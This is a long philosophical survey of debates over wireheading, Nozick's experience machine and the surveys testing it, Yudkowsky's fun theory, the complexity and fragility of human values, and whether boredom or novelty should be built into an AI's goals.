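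Each group had only 24 students, according to Weijers (2018) in *Experience Machine Experiments*. The Monaco result therefore represents 12 people, and the true share among such students could easily be anywhere between 30% and 70%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the 13% as the general result of reversing the choice and does not mention the prison, which makes the effect look much larger than it was. Even someone who cares a great deal about reality has a good reason to stay in a simulation if the alternative is prison.

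In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) tried to remove the biases instead of reversing them. He gave Nozick's original story to 79 people, and 16% said they would plug in. Another 82 people read about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. About 55% said Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life.

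Weijers also tested versions between these two, so it is possible to see roughly how much each change mattered.

| Change to the story | Rise in the share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Reducing irrelevant factors | 16 percentage points |
| Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself | 12 percentage points |
| Splitting the stranger's past between machine and reality | 12 percentage points |

The last change is the most direct test of status quo bias, and it accounts for less than a third of the rise. Choosing for a stranger probably also weakens people's attachment to their present lives, so a fair estimate for the bias is 12 to 24 percentage points. Even an effect this large would not turn 84% refusing into a clear majority accepting.

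Distrust of the machine also explains some refusals. Of the people who refused in Nozick's original version, 34% rejected part of the story, such as by worrying that the machine would break down. Without them, about 44 of the remaining 57 people refused, or 77%. Others may have felt the same distrust but not written it down, which could be why cleaning up the story had a larger effect than this calculation suggests.

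Philosophers are no better than other people at following the rules of the story. Guido Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019) found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misread or resisted the story, compared with 39% of other people, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The study also describes participants who refused the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it for good.

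Boris's life in the machine is far more enjoyable than his real one, so even people who think reality matters somewhat, but pleasure matters more, would send him back to the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and gave it to 81 people online, 73 of whom chose the real life. Seven of the eight who chose the machine had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

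The survey did not offer the answer a hedonist should give, that the two lives were equally good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a serious mistake. Rowland replied that participants also had to explain their answers, and that only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. Most said that reality matters in itself.

Even so, choosing reality in this version doesn't mean giving up any pleasure. Someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should still pick the real life, because of the 5% chance that reality matters too. The result therefore shows that nearly everyone gives reality some weight, though perhaps very little.

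### Reality or other people?

Reality may matter to people mainly because their friends and families are in it. The philosopher Basil Smith argued in 2011 that De Brigard had mistaken the students' reasonable wish to keep their relationships for a bias. If they left a simulation, they would lose every relationship they had.

Weijers tested this in 2018. Of 140 people in the United States, 42% said they should accept a permanent place in a machine offering a more enjoyable life with simulated versions of the people they loved. Another 101 people read the same story, except that all their friends and family had already entered their own machines and were out of reach. Of this group, 68% said they should accept, so the refusal rate fell by almost half when staying in reality no longer meant keeping one's family.

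This supports Smith's view, and it also shows what kind of reality people care about. Many who refused in the first version apparently wanted their real friends rather than copies. That is still caring about something beyond their own experience, since they knew the copies would be better company. When they could not have their real friends either way, many accepted the copies.

*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) describes a case in which the last person on Earth can stay in familiar surroundings or enter a machine that simulates their old relationships. Weijers expected people to choose the simulation and concluded that reality matters less than people do. He had no survey results for this case.

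The survey closest to Stock's prediction is in *Nozick's experience machine*, where Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with a pill that produces pleasant experiences. Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. People may have distrusted the pill less because it is more familiar than a tank with electrodes. But the pill also leaves them able to see the world and talk to their friends, so the rise could equally mean that they object to losing contact with reality. About half still refused the pill, as Yudkowsky had.

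De Brigard still holds his view. In the abstract of *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he cites risk aversion as well as status quo bias, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But the other residents of Second Life are real people, so a friendship there can be as real as one by letter. *Contact with reality*, a later LessWrong post, makes the related point that being plugged into a machine does not determine how much contact with reality a person has.

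On these figures, nearly everyone cares at least somewhat about living in reality, but about half would give it up for a much more enjoyable life. Support for wireheading is probably lower, because the machines in Weijers's surveys offered lives that included striving, tough decisions and even grief. Someone who would accept such a life could still refuse a wire that provides only bliss.

### muflax's challenge

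Surveys record what people say they would choose, but muflax doubted that people know why they say it. He thought most of the arguments he had collected against wireheading were circular or depended on thought experiments that did not work on him. He asked how anyone knows that something is a "value", what it is a value for, and how they would find out if they were wrong. He suspected that people confuse their feelings about an imagined future with caring about the future itself.

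He gave a simpler account of himself, saying that he predicts which actions will feel rewarding and does them. If he got something he wanted and it brought no reward, he would conclude that he had predicted badly or that someone had ripped him off, not that he valued it for its own sake.

muflax also noticed that his intentions seemed to come from nowhere and that a reason appeared only afterwards. The same thing happens more dramatically in split-brain patients, who have had surgery to disconnect the two halves of their brain. One half may act on an instruction that the other never saw, and the patient then confidently invents a reason for it. muflax thought that "I value real achievement" might be an invention of this kind, or a way of impressing others.

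The wish to impress others is probably not the main reason people choose reality, because the 73 who chose it in Rowland's survey were online workers answering a stranger's questionnaire about a fictional man. They could still have been deceiving themselves, which no questionnaire can rule out.

One commenter closely copied the post but replaced bliss with torture. In this version, a procedure finds and stimulates all of a brain's punishment circuitry, like "a vastly improved box jellyfish". If bliss is worth little without complex values or real objects, then pure torture without them should not be very bad either, which nobody believes.

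The mirror case refutes one view people might hold about the Stock pill, that the value of a feeling is multiplied by the value of the real thing it is attached to. On that view, 10 units of pain attached to nothing real would come to −10 × 0, or zero, and the torture would not matter. Yudkowsky is not committed to this view, since he said he values not having a headache for its own sake.

Adding the components avoids the absurd result. Suppose an ordinary life has 2 units of pleasure and 12 of everything else, totaling 14. A wirehead has 10 units of pleasure and a torture victim has −10, and neither has anything else. On these totals, torture is terrible, and wireheading is good but worse than an ordinary life. But if engineers raised the wirehead's pleasure to 20, wireheading would be better than the ordinary life. Someone who accepts that pure feeling counts by itself, but rejects wireheading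 at any intensity, has to explain why more pleasure eventually stops adding value or why no amount of it can replace certain other goods.

Several commenters told muflax that a wirehead is as good as dead, because someone who walks into a room, never comes out and never affects anything again might as well have been shot. But someone locked in a room in permanent agony also has no effect on the world, and it would be monstrous to treat them as already dead and beyond help. What happens inside the room therefore matters, and the commenters needed to explain why pleasure there counts for nothing.

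A better version of the reply concerns identity. If the procedure removes memory, interests and personality, whatever feels the bliss afterwards may not be the person who agreed to it. Another LessWrong reader said he did not care about the pleasure of the resulting orgasmium and would not give up his existence for it. This is a good reason for an individual to refuse such a procedure, but it doesn't apply to a wire that leaves memory and character intact. It also would not persuade denisbider, who cared about the total amount of pleasure and not about who felt it.

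### The paperclip reply

The best answer to muflax came from a commenter who described a hypothetical machine instead of a person. The machine's goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. It lists its available actions, uses its model of the world to predict how many paperclips would exist after each, and takes the action with the highest prediction. One of those actions is to change its own estimate of how many paperclips exist to a number higher than anyone could count to.

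| Action | Paperclips the machine predicts | Estimate it would hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Build a factory | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rewrite its own estimate | 1,000 | Astronomically large |

The machine bases its choice on the middle column. Under its present model, changing a number in its memory makes no paperclips, so it builds the factory. It correctly predicts that it would rate the rewritten estimate highly, but that prediction doesn't affect its choice.

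muflax had said that he couldn't understand the claim that people value outside things, as opposed to the feelings these bring. The paperclip machine makes the claim easy to understand. All of its information about paperclips comes through its own internal states, but it aims at the paperclips.

muflax accepted that such machines are possible and asked why anyone thought humans were like that. One could also build a machine that chooses by the last column, a sort of paperclip thermostat that just tries to push up its own reading. It would rewrite its estimate at once. He thought evolution could easily have produced minds of this second type, because they are simpler and would have worked well enough on the savannah, where nobody could reach into their own brain and change the reading.

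The commenter replied that a creature unable to tell its estimates from reality could not think abstractly, let alone invent neuroscience. People can tell the two apart. muflax answered that he could tell hundreds of monospace fonts apart, but that this did not make fonts one of his terminal values. He was right that people can draw a distinction without caring about it.

The commenter's better evidence was what people say and do. Many say they do not want to be wireheaded, and beliefs about one's own desires are surely at least somewhat more likely to be true than false. People also pursue things they know will not make them happy. muflax called a special concern for the outside world a needlessly complex hypothesis, because mistaken introspection and signalling already explain the same statements. He added that reward trains human minds, so they should always wirehead if they can.

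That last step does not follow. Reward can shape what someone wants without becoming what they want. Parents may praise a child for telling the truth until the child grows into an adult who tells it even when nobody will ever know. The praise produced the honesty, but the adult is not seeking praise and would not usually accept a drug that made lies feel honest. People who learn by reward could therefore resemble either machine, or each in different parts of their lives. Someone who eats sweets out of boredom is close to the thermostat, unlike a parent who would choose Fyfe's second option.

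Even if humans do resemble the paperclip maximiser, it doesn't follow that they should. The machine's goal is coherent, but nobody else has any reason to share it. An ethical hedonist can likewise say that a person's desire for real discoveries makes sense, but that satisfying it is worthless unless someone enjoys the result. The commenter accepted this limit and told muflax that he could at most convince him that he was "allowed to value non-wireheading".

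Another reader pointed out that muflax treated reward as the obvious goal for anyone who could not justify a different one. But muflax's questions are just as hard for a hedonist to answer. Someone who says they value bliss for its own sake is also relying on introspection, and could also be inventing a reason afterwards. muflax said he was not endorsing wireheading, though it seemed to him about as nice as a complicated universe full of people having fun, and much easier to arrange.

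## What did fun theory say a good life needs besides pleasure?

In his posts on fun theory, Yudkowsky asked what would still be worth doing once machines had solved people's practical problems. His answers include difficulty, learning and novelty. He was trying to describe roughly the universe that muflax considered about as nice as bliss but harder to arrange, a complicated one full of people having fun. He had already explained in 2007 why he thought people want so many different things.

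### Many drives instead of one goal

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) starts from the puzzle of why a species as clever as humans wants anything besides spreading its genes. Natural selection favours genes according to how many copies they leave, including copies in relatives, a measure biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. Yet nobody had this concept before the twentieth century, and people happily use condoms.

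A creature with reproduction as its only goal is possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that starving creatures leave no offspring, and it would give up sweets once they did more harm than good. A grandmother with this goal would look after her grandchildren until she became a drain on the family, and then kill herself. Such a creature would not need hunger or curiosity as separate drives, as long as it knew how food and knowledge helped it reproduce.

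Yudkowsky's explanation of why humans are not like this depends on the order in which brains developed:

1. Early animals could not plan far ahead. None of them could work out that sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat, that fat gets an animal through the winter, and that an animal alive in spring can mate.
2. Selection could still favour brains that found certain things immediately rewarding, if those things had usually led to offspring. An apple tasted good, and the animal only had to learn where to get more.
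3. Over millions of years animals accumulated many such rewards, for eating, sex, building nests, helping siblings, forming alliances and discovering things.
4. When human ancestors became able to plan, a fairly small change to the brain let them plan for the rewards they already had. Replacing all of these with one abstract goal would have meant redesigning the brain, which evolution cannot do quickly.

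Evolution selected only for reproductive success, but it produced what Yudkowsky called "a thousand shards of desire". People now seek sweetness, music, status and knowledge whether or not these help them reproduce, and Yudkowsky counted such things as terminal values, meaning things wanted for their own sake.

This is a good explanation of why people have no single drive. It is a weaker argument against hedonism, because it describes brains that plan to obtain rewards, which is what muflax thought humans had. A hedonist can accept the whole history and say that people want only pleasure and have many ways of getting it. Yudkowsky also has to claim that rewards lead people to want the rewarded things for their own sake, as a child praised for honesty can become an adult who is honest when nobody is watching. The history also doesn't show that the desires are worth keeping. Yudkowsky answered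 "So what?" when he noticed that his own distaste for a single-minded life came from evolution too.

### Difficulty and learning

In *High Challenge* Yudkowsky imagined a future in which machines do all the work and people play computer games to avoid boredom. Players get other programs to help with the hard parts. But it is wasteful for one programmer to make a game harder while another makes it easier, so someone removes the hard parts, and people end up staring forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN".

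Yudkowsky concluded that people should want to replace bad work with better work, not to abolish effort. A goal for a very long life has to be good to pursue as well as good to achieve, because otherwise the person will have nothing left to do after achieving it. He called goals about the state of the world at one time "3D", and goals about how things go over time "4D". Curing cancer is a very important 3D goal. If someone had spent twenty years looking for a cure and an alien offered them one for thirty dollars, Yudkowsky thought they should buy it. But a civilisation spread over many galaxies could not make curing cancer its long-term purpose.

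One reader doubted that the distinction matters, since memories of the past are part of the brain's present state. But the distinction matters when memories are false. Suppose one woman won a race yesterday, and another has an implanted memory of winning, a forged medal and friends with implanted memories of cheering. The two women could be in the same state today, even though only the first ran. Yudkowsky wanted the real race, with real rivals, a real chance of losing, the runner's own effort and a conscious person to experience it.

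He had refused the Stock pill because it left out the discovery, and here he added that effort also matters. His only argument against a life of passive pleasure was that he did not want to become a "happy blob", which he said was reason enough for him. It is also a reason for anyone who shares the preference. A commenter who had spent over 1,000 hours on the online game *World of Warcraft* described how easily a designer can make players feel they are progressing when they achieve little. The commenter said that the goals were clear, the player only ever moved up, and the trickle of points and gold seemed "akin to wireheading".

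Yudkowsky's next post, *Complex Novelty* (2008), starts with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as software and has a program that gives him a new passion at random intervals. He has written more than 300 comic operas and spent 67 years studying the brain. His current passion is making table legs. He has finished 162,329 and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Yudkowsky found the passage horrifying. He argued that if Peer can edit himself to love making table legs, he could as easily edit himself to love noughts and crosses, or become a limbless blob having orgasms.

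His main complaint was that Peer learns nothing from the latest table leg that he did not learn from the others. This is a problem for anyone who expects to live a very long time, because learning uses up fun. Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube discovers general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. A second cube can still be enjoyable, but the solver doesn't make those discoveries again. Cleverer people learn faster, so they should run out of fun sooner.

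Yudkowsky replied that cleverer minds also have more to discover. A chimpanzee cannot exhaust the Rubik's Cube because it cannot understand the cube at all. The number of problems a brain of size N can represent grows like 2^N. Only some of those are fun, being neither trivial nor hopeless, but he thought that even if the number of fun problems grew only as fast as N², nobody would run out before moving on to a larger mind. The growth rate alone cannot establish that, because how long the supply lasts also depends on its starting size and on how fast the larger mind uses it up.

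Yudkowsky took some further encouragement from the "Busy Beaver" problem, which asks for the most steps a simple computing machine with N states can run before it stops. The answers for one to five states are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870, though the last was only a conjecture until an online collaboration proved it in 2024. No single program can compute the answer for every N, which suggests that mathematics will never run out of new ideas. He called this suggestive but not conclusive, and admitted that studying ever larger machines might not make an exciting life.

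Several readers worried less about running out of novelty than about whether it would be worth having. One expected people to copy insights directly from brain to brain, which would make learning anything the slow way a pretence. This reader saw no difference between solving one more arbitrary mathematical problem and making one more table leg. Another was not horrified by orgasmium and much preferred it to an eternity of proving useless theorems "like Sysiphus". A third asked whether Yudkowsky would refuse to make even the four legs needed for a table. People enjoy many things that teach them nothing, and they can value those things without wanting to be a blob.

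### Complexity and fragility

In *Value is Fragile*, posted in January 2009, Yudkowsky argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless human values shape it in detail. His argument combines the claim that values are complex with the claim that they are fragile, and people often confuse the two.

Complexity of value is the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a full description of something. A million letter A's in a row have low complexity, since a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. If values are complex in this sense, no short rule such as "maximise pleasure" can capture them.

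Arbital splits the thesis into two claims, that values consist of many independent facts and that nobody can compress these facts into a simple principle. To support the first, it quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, "adventure and novelty", and a good reputation. A hedonist would say that people list these things because they enjoy them, so the list alone is not decisive.

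For the second part, Arbital uses a counting argument. There are far more long strings of data than short ones, so most long strings have no shorter description. It estimates that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be shortened by even ten bytes. Ten bytes are 80 bits, so the true share is much smaller, at less than one in a million billion billion. But this applies to strings picked at random, and values did not arise at random. Centuries of planetary observations fill many volumes, for example, yet a few laws of motion reproduce most of them. The counting argument is only a reason to distrust any particular simple theory of value before hearing the case for it.

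Fragility of value is the thesis that leaving out even a small part of human values could ruin the result. Suppose a complete specification of a worthwhile life took 1,000 bytes. An AI with only 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, for example if the missing bytes contained the requirement that somebody be conscious. The Alignment Forum's page on complexity of value compares this to dialling nine out of ten digits of a phone number correctly, which does not reach a person 90% similar to your friend.

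A phone number is fragile but not complex, since ten digits are a very short description. Other things are complex but not fragile.

| | Small errors do little harm | Small errors can ruin it |
|---|---|---|
| **Short description** | A thermostat setting | A phone number |
| **Long description** | A photograph | A computer program |

Someone could therefore accept that human values are complex and still expect an AI with a slightly wrong version of them to create a slightly worse world. Yudkowsky thought values were more like the computer program. He gave three examples of a single omission that would ruin everything: an AI whose values include nothing against repetition, one that aims to make people feel they have made discoveries or found love whether or not they have, and one that makes real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. He did not think every omission would be as bad.

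Whether he was right depends partly on how different goods combine. If they add up, a future without novelty loses only what novelty contributes, and a single repeated experience of love or beauty is still worth a great deal. If each good has little value without the others, losing one is catastrophic. One reader compared values to a tower, which is more likely to fall after losing one beam if it stands on four large beams than on 25 small ones. The answer also depends on how powerful the AI is. A weak system that gives no weight to novelty will leave most of it in place by accident, but a strong one will give up all of it for a tiny gain in anything it optimizes for.

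### The boredom argument

Repetition is the example most relevant to bliss, and Yudkowsky had examined it eleven days earlier in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). He named boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would damage the future most.

He used "boredom" to mean a dislike of only some kinds of repetition. People get bored of playing one level of a video game, and changing the colour of a few pixels doesn't help. He proposed that the things we should not tire of are either very basic, such as breathing, or very general, such as reasoning from evidence, and that we should look for novelty in between, in activities that teach us something new. He admitted that boredom probably didn't work this way at present; he was describing how it should work in the long run.

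Taken together, the two posts contain this argument:

1. A mind could share almost all human values and lack only boredom.
2. Such a mind would search for good experiences only while searching paid off. It would then repeat the best one it had found.
3. A future that consists of one experience repeated to the end of time would be almost worthless, even if that experience was wonderful once.
4. Therefore an AI needs to value novelty for its own sake, and a goal such as "give people the best possible experiences" is not enough.

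To illustrate the second step, imagine an agent with a million moments to fill. Each experience takes one moment and is worth between 0 and 100 points, with every value equally likely, and the agent can learn an experience's value only by having it. The agent samples 1,000 experiences and repeats the best one 999,000 times. It gets about 50,000 points from the samples. The best sample will typically be worth about 99.9 points, so the agent gets about 99.8 million from the repetitions. The maximum possible total is 100 million.

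In fact it should search slightly longer. For a plan of this kind, the best number of samples is about the square root of twice the number of moments, or roughly 1,400 here. In a longer future, repetition takes up a larger share of the time. With a billion moments, the best number of samples would be about 45,000, but the share of time spent searching would fall from 0.14% to 0.0045%.

If an experience loses a tenth of its value each time the agent repeats it, one worth 100 points at first is worth 90 the second time and 81 the third. Even endless repetition would yield no more than 1,000 points in total. The old plan now earns only about 51,000 points, nearly all of them from the samples.

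With an unlimited supply of new experiences, the best plan is to repeat one only while the next repetition is worth at least about 59.5 points. The threshold is above 50, the average value of a new experience, because a new experience may also be worth repeating.

| Value the first time | Value of later repetitions | Times the agent has it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90, 81, 72.9, 65.6, 59.0 | 5 |
| 80 | 72, 64.8, 58.3 | 3 |
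| 70 | 63, 56.7 | 2 |
| 60 | 54 | 1 |
| 20 | 18 | 1 |

After this small change to what it values, the agent has about 530,000 different experiences, none more than five times, and earns about 59.5 million points. Before the change, almost all of its experiences were repeats.

This is still not quite what Yudkowsky wanted. One of his readers observed that interest recovers, so someone who eats strawberries every six months may enjoy them about as much each time. Suppose an experience regains its full value once the agent has done 999 other things. The agent could then sample 10,000 experiences, pick the best thousand and repeat them in rotation for the rest of its existence, earning about 95 points a moment. Its life would be pleasant and varied, but it would never learn anything again. To avoid this routine, the agent would have to value learning or novelty directly, not merely enjoy things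 less when it has just done them.

Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky had described human boredom or only his own. Many people, he argued, seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, with money, status and sex as the prizes, and want a new car mainly to show off. Another commenter contrasted players who enjoy the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times with those who need each new *Final Fantasy*. Others replied that the lives Hanson described contain more variety than he allowed, and that a *Mario Kart* player may notice finer differences each time or play for the company. People vary in how much novelty they want, and a future designed for Yudkowsky's taste might suit some badly. But hardly anyone would choose to repeat one lap of *Mario Kart* for a billion years, which is all the argument assumes.

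### Would any good search produce boredom?

The commenter timtyler disputed the second step. He argued that an agent that keeps sampling the same place searches badly, so any efficient agent will tend to move on when it stops finding anything. He considered boredom a "universal instrumental value", meaning that it is useful for almost any goal, so nobody needs to program it in. Yudkowsky's AI stopped exploring only because his example assumed that nothing was left to find. In a 2011 discussion of Yudkowsky's conference paper on complex values, timtyler added that learning how to expand through a galaxy would require such large experiments that exploring would last a very long time.

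Yudkowsky wrote that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips will put some resources into finding better ways to make them, but less as the improvements get smaller. It will spend most of its time making paperclips by the best known method. Human boredom is an inefficient way of exploring. It began as a means to other ends, but people now want novelty for its own sake.

A mathematical result supports him for cases where the world stays the same. In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins analysed an agent that repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards are fixed but unknown, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. They proved that the most efficient methods keep trying the worse options forever, but that the number of these trials grows only with the logarithm of the total number of choices. An agent that chooses a million times makes about twice as many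 of these trials as one that chooses a thousand times, so almost all of its later choices are the same.

timtyler's view looks better when rewards change over time, because an efficient agent then has to keep checking its options. A commenter under *Value is Fragile* made a similar point about power, arguing that only an AI with no serious rivals can pursue one goal in one way, since competitors would force each other to keep adapting. Even then, each competitor would explore new ways of winning, and might have no interest in variety for the people in its care.

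Research on human boredom suggests that both sides were partly right. In three experiments reported in 2016, Andra Geana and colleagues found that people became more bored when a task offered little useful information, and that more boredom went with more exploring. This fits timtyler's idea that boredom is a signal to search elsewhere. But Shane Bench and Heather Lench found in 2019 that bored volunteers were more willing to choose something new even when it was unpleasant, which is hard to explain if boredom only directs people towards better rewards.

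Peterson and Verstynen (2019) give a reason why a drive to explore might become independent of reward. A bee that explores only to find better flowers must decide whether to return to a known flower or look for another, a problem that mathematicians cannot solve in general. But many animals also learn a simplified model of their surroundings, and for that purpose information is useful whether or not it leads to food. Animals that seek information for its own sake avoid the bee's problem. Peterson and Verstynen were writing about exploration, not boredom, but their account resembles the godshatter argument in that an animal comes to pursue a useful means as an end.

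If so, timtyler was probably right about why boredom evolved, and Yudkowsky was right that an ideal searcher need not keep it. An AI with enough computing power to plan its search directly could do without a separate drive against boredom. In the comments, Yudkowsky's rough estimate was that evolved aliens would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, and had a medium chance of sharing human boredom. For a paperclip maximiser, he rated the chance of pleasure and pain as medium and of boredom as low.

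### A hedonist's answer

Nothing in this debate gives a hedonist much reason to want novelty. A hedonist would provide variety for people now, who need it to avoid boredom and keep enjoying themselves, but that need comes from how their brains work, and engineers could change that. In the illustration, an agent whose experiences fade earns 59.5 million points, and one whose experiences stay fresh earns 99.85 million. If the points measure pleasure, the hedonist should remove the fading and repeat the best experience. A commenter under *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to "collapse … into orgasmium" once people had met their other obligations, such as preventing suffering.

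*Utopic Nightmares*, a later LessWrong post, applies the same reasoning to surprise. If people turned out to need unpredictability to feel excited, they could edit that need away too. Yudkowsky allowed some editing of this kind. He described a small fear that if he ever fully understood intelligence, every problem would seem like the same procedure again, but he thought a mind able to edit itself could reasonably exempt its own thought processes from boredom. He and the hedonist disagree about which kinds of boredom to keep. He would keep the kinds that lead people to new insights, because he values the insights.

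One reply to the hedonist is that boredom keeps options open. *Against Against Boredom* presents a toy moral theory in which an agent acts to keep as many different future states as possible within reach, which it cannot do if it never wants to leave its present one. This explains why boredom is useful to a creature that has to look after itself, but someone in the care of a friendly AI might not need it. A commenter on the same post raised the more practical objection that the only way to find out that an experience is the best available is to move far enough away from it to compare. A cautious hedonist should therefore remove boredom last, after a very long search.

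Hedonists could also agree with Yudkowsky if they held that exact repetitions of an experience add nothing to the first. A universe full of copies would then contain only one moment's worth of pleasure, and someone who wanted more would have to produce different pleasures. Egan's Peer once built a simulation that returned him exactly to his starting state, and realised that he would lose nothing by running it once and stopping. Nick Bostrom argued against this view in 2006, holding that two brains in identical states have twice as much experience as one. Most hedonists would presumably agree with him, since they would not consider a second, identical torture harmless. Tiny differences between the copies, such as a game designer might make by changing the colour of a few pixels, would also be enough to make the pleasures count as different.

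### Later versions of the question

Bostrom returned to the problem at book length in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He assumed that people develop superintelligence safely and govern it well, so that nothing requires human effort, a condition he called "post-instrumentality". *High Challenge* describes the same world, in which machines can do every job and help with every game.

Alexander, who in 2010 had left open whether altruists should serve wanting or liking, pointed out in *Book Review: Deep Utopia* that the utopia's inhabitants need not feel bored or empty. People already describe drug trips as the most meaningful experiences of their lives, and a technology that can do anything to a brain could supply that feeling in any quantity. The remaining worry is that their happiness would be unwarranted, and that producing it this way would be a kind of cheating. This shifts the dispute from whether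 people feel bored to whether their lives are in fact repetitive or pointless, and hedonists deny that the second question matters.

Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* lists several things Bostrom considered that might make such a life worthwhile: increasing the amount of "interestingness" in the universe, honouring tradition, seeking enchantment and accepting a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs something only you can do. The gift is an ingenious answer to the problem of effort, because a machine cannot do the task if the friend specifically wants you to do it. But friends who invent tasks only to keep each other busy resemble the programmer who makes a game harder so that another can make it easier.

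Interestingness is the closest of these to Yudkowsky's novelty, and Bostrom asked whether very long lives and enormous populations would use it up. The reviewer at the Bayesian Investor blog (2024) wrote that many pages on the subject mainly convinced him that he was confused about it. Part of the difficulty is scale. A person's thousandth year might be full of things that are new to them even though someone else has already done each one, so a future could be interesting to everyone living in it and still look repetitive to an observer surveying the whole.

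*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues for a milder version of the fragility thesis. It claims that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value that is possible, and that many futures that seem wonderful fall far short. By its measure, a perfect future is more than twice as good as another future if an even chance of perfection or early extinction is better than the certainty of that other future. Someone can accept this view and still think that a flawed future is worth a great deal, which the example of the missing 50 bytes does not allow.

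A companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), adds that a narrow target need not be hard to hit if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because early aircraft designers could learn from a crash and build another plane, whereas people might not get a second attempt after building a powerful AI with slightly wrong goals.

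In December 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge took up timtyler's question about evolution and search in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego. Millidge contrasted "AI monotheism", in which one system takes control, with "AI polytheism", in which many compete, and asked how human values might survive in the second case. A LessWrong commenter on the talk agreed that the drives Millidge listed are useful to creatures that have to cooperate, but argued that human values are still largely arbitrary, because evolution could have produced other tool-using, social omnivores with instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Competition might therefore preserve some sort of curiosity among AIs but not the human wish for a life that keeps changing.

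## Could human values turn out to be simple after reflection?

LessWrong's usual objection to maximising pleasure was that human values are too complex for such a goal. Wei Dai questioned this twice. In January 2010 he argued that people with complex values might still choose a simple future, perhaps one full of orgasmium. In July 2011 he asked why we should think human values are complex, since people might discard most of their present drives after thinking about them.

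### Complex values and a simple future

His 2010 argument starts with an imaginary alien who has all the values of a typical human, plus an overriding desire to fill the universe with orgasmium. As long as the alien can't do that, he keeps friends, eats good meals and behaves much like anyone else. If he passes his values on to a superintelligent AI, it will turn nearly everything into orgasmium, even though his values are no simpler than a human's.

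Wei Dai suspected that people might resemble the alien, because many human desires do not grow with the resources available. Someone who controlled a galaxy could satisfy their wishes for company and good food with a tiny part of it. Any desire that did keep growing would then determine how they used the rest.

Suppose satisfying all of a person's limited desires takes one unit of resources and is worth 100 points, while each unit spent on orgasmium is worth 1 point. With only one unit, the person spends it on an ordinary life. With a million units, they spend one on an ordinary life and 999,999 on orgasmium, for a total of 1,000,099 points. An AI that maximized only pleasure would spend all million units on orgasmium and score 1,000,000 points, about 0.01% less.

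If human values work like this, programmers could give an AI only the few desires that scale and skip the dangerous job of extracting all the others from human brains. Wei Dai did not yet recommend this. He first wanted to know how much value the shortcut would lose compared with the likely loss from errors in extraction.

He also pointed out that the shortcut assumes values add. If the limited desires multiply the value of pleasure instead, an AI that ignores them achieves nothing. In this example, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance values multiply should expect the shortcut to lose about a fifth of the value, so it would be worth taking only if extraction were likely to lose more.

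The missing 0.01% also includes the life of every existing person. If 100 points seems too low, raising it to 100 million makes ordinary lives outweigh a million units of orgasmium. But for any finite number, a large enough supply of resources reverses the result. A better objection is that the desire that scales may be for knowledge or variety rather than pleasure. Wei Dai said he did not know which of his own desires would keep growing.

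timtyler thought LessWrong had the matter backwards, because simple goals often produce complex results. The goal of winning at Go has led to elaborate Go-playing programs, and filling the universe with orgasmium would require fusion power, interstellar travel and victory over any rival civilisations. Other readers replied that a difficult project can still have a short description, which makes it simple in the sense that matters here. timtyler was right that a detailed description of one actual galactic civilisation would be long. But people who want a complex future usually want conscious minds leading varied lives, and an orgasmium factory with a complicated fleet would not give them that.

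### Wanting, liking and approving

Wei Dai's 2011 challenge drew on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a series of sixteen posts that Yvain (Scott Alexander) wrote that year about whether people have goals. The robot in the title has no goal, only a program that makes it fire a laser at anything blue. It seems to be trying to reduce the amount of blue in the world, but it fires at a blue hologram and ignores the projector that produces it.

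Alexander thought much human behaviour is similar. In *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited* (2011) he described people who crave popcorn at the cinema but never think of it in a used-car showroom. They have learned to eat it in only one of these settings, although they would enjoy it equally in both. He also described gamblers who hate sitting at a slot machine but stay because the next pull might win. He concluded that looking for a "preference" behind such cases oversimplifies them. One reader saw nothing odd about a preference for popcorn that depends on location. That seems right for popcorn, but it doesn't resolve the case of the gamblers, because their behaviour doesn't show whether they want to gamble at all.

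Later in the series, Alexander added a third attitude, approving, to wanting and liking. People approve of something when the thought of doing it fits their picture of who they want to be. His examples cover every combination of the three.

| Wanted? | Liked? | Approved of? | Alexander's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Romantic love |
| Yes | Yes | No | Heroin, for an addict who wishes to quit |
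| Yes | No | Yes | Disc golf, which he played daily and found infuriating |
| Yes | No | No | Coffee, for a friend who no longer enjoyed it |
| No | Yes | Yes | Reading non-fiction |
| No | Yes | No | Heroin, for someone who has never taken it |
| No | No | Yes | Working in a soup kitchen |
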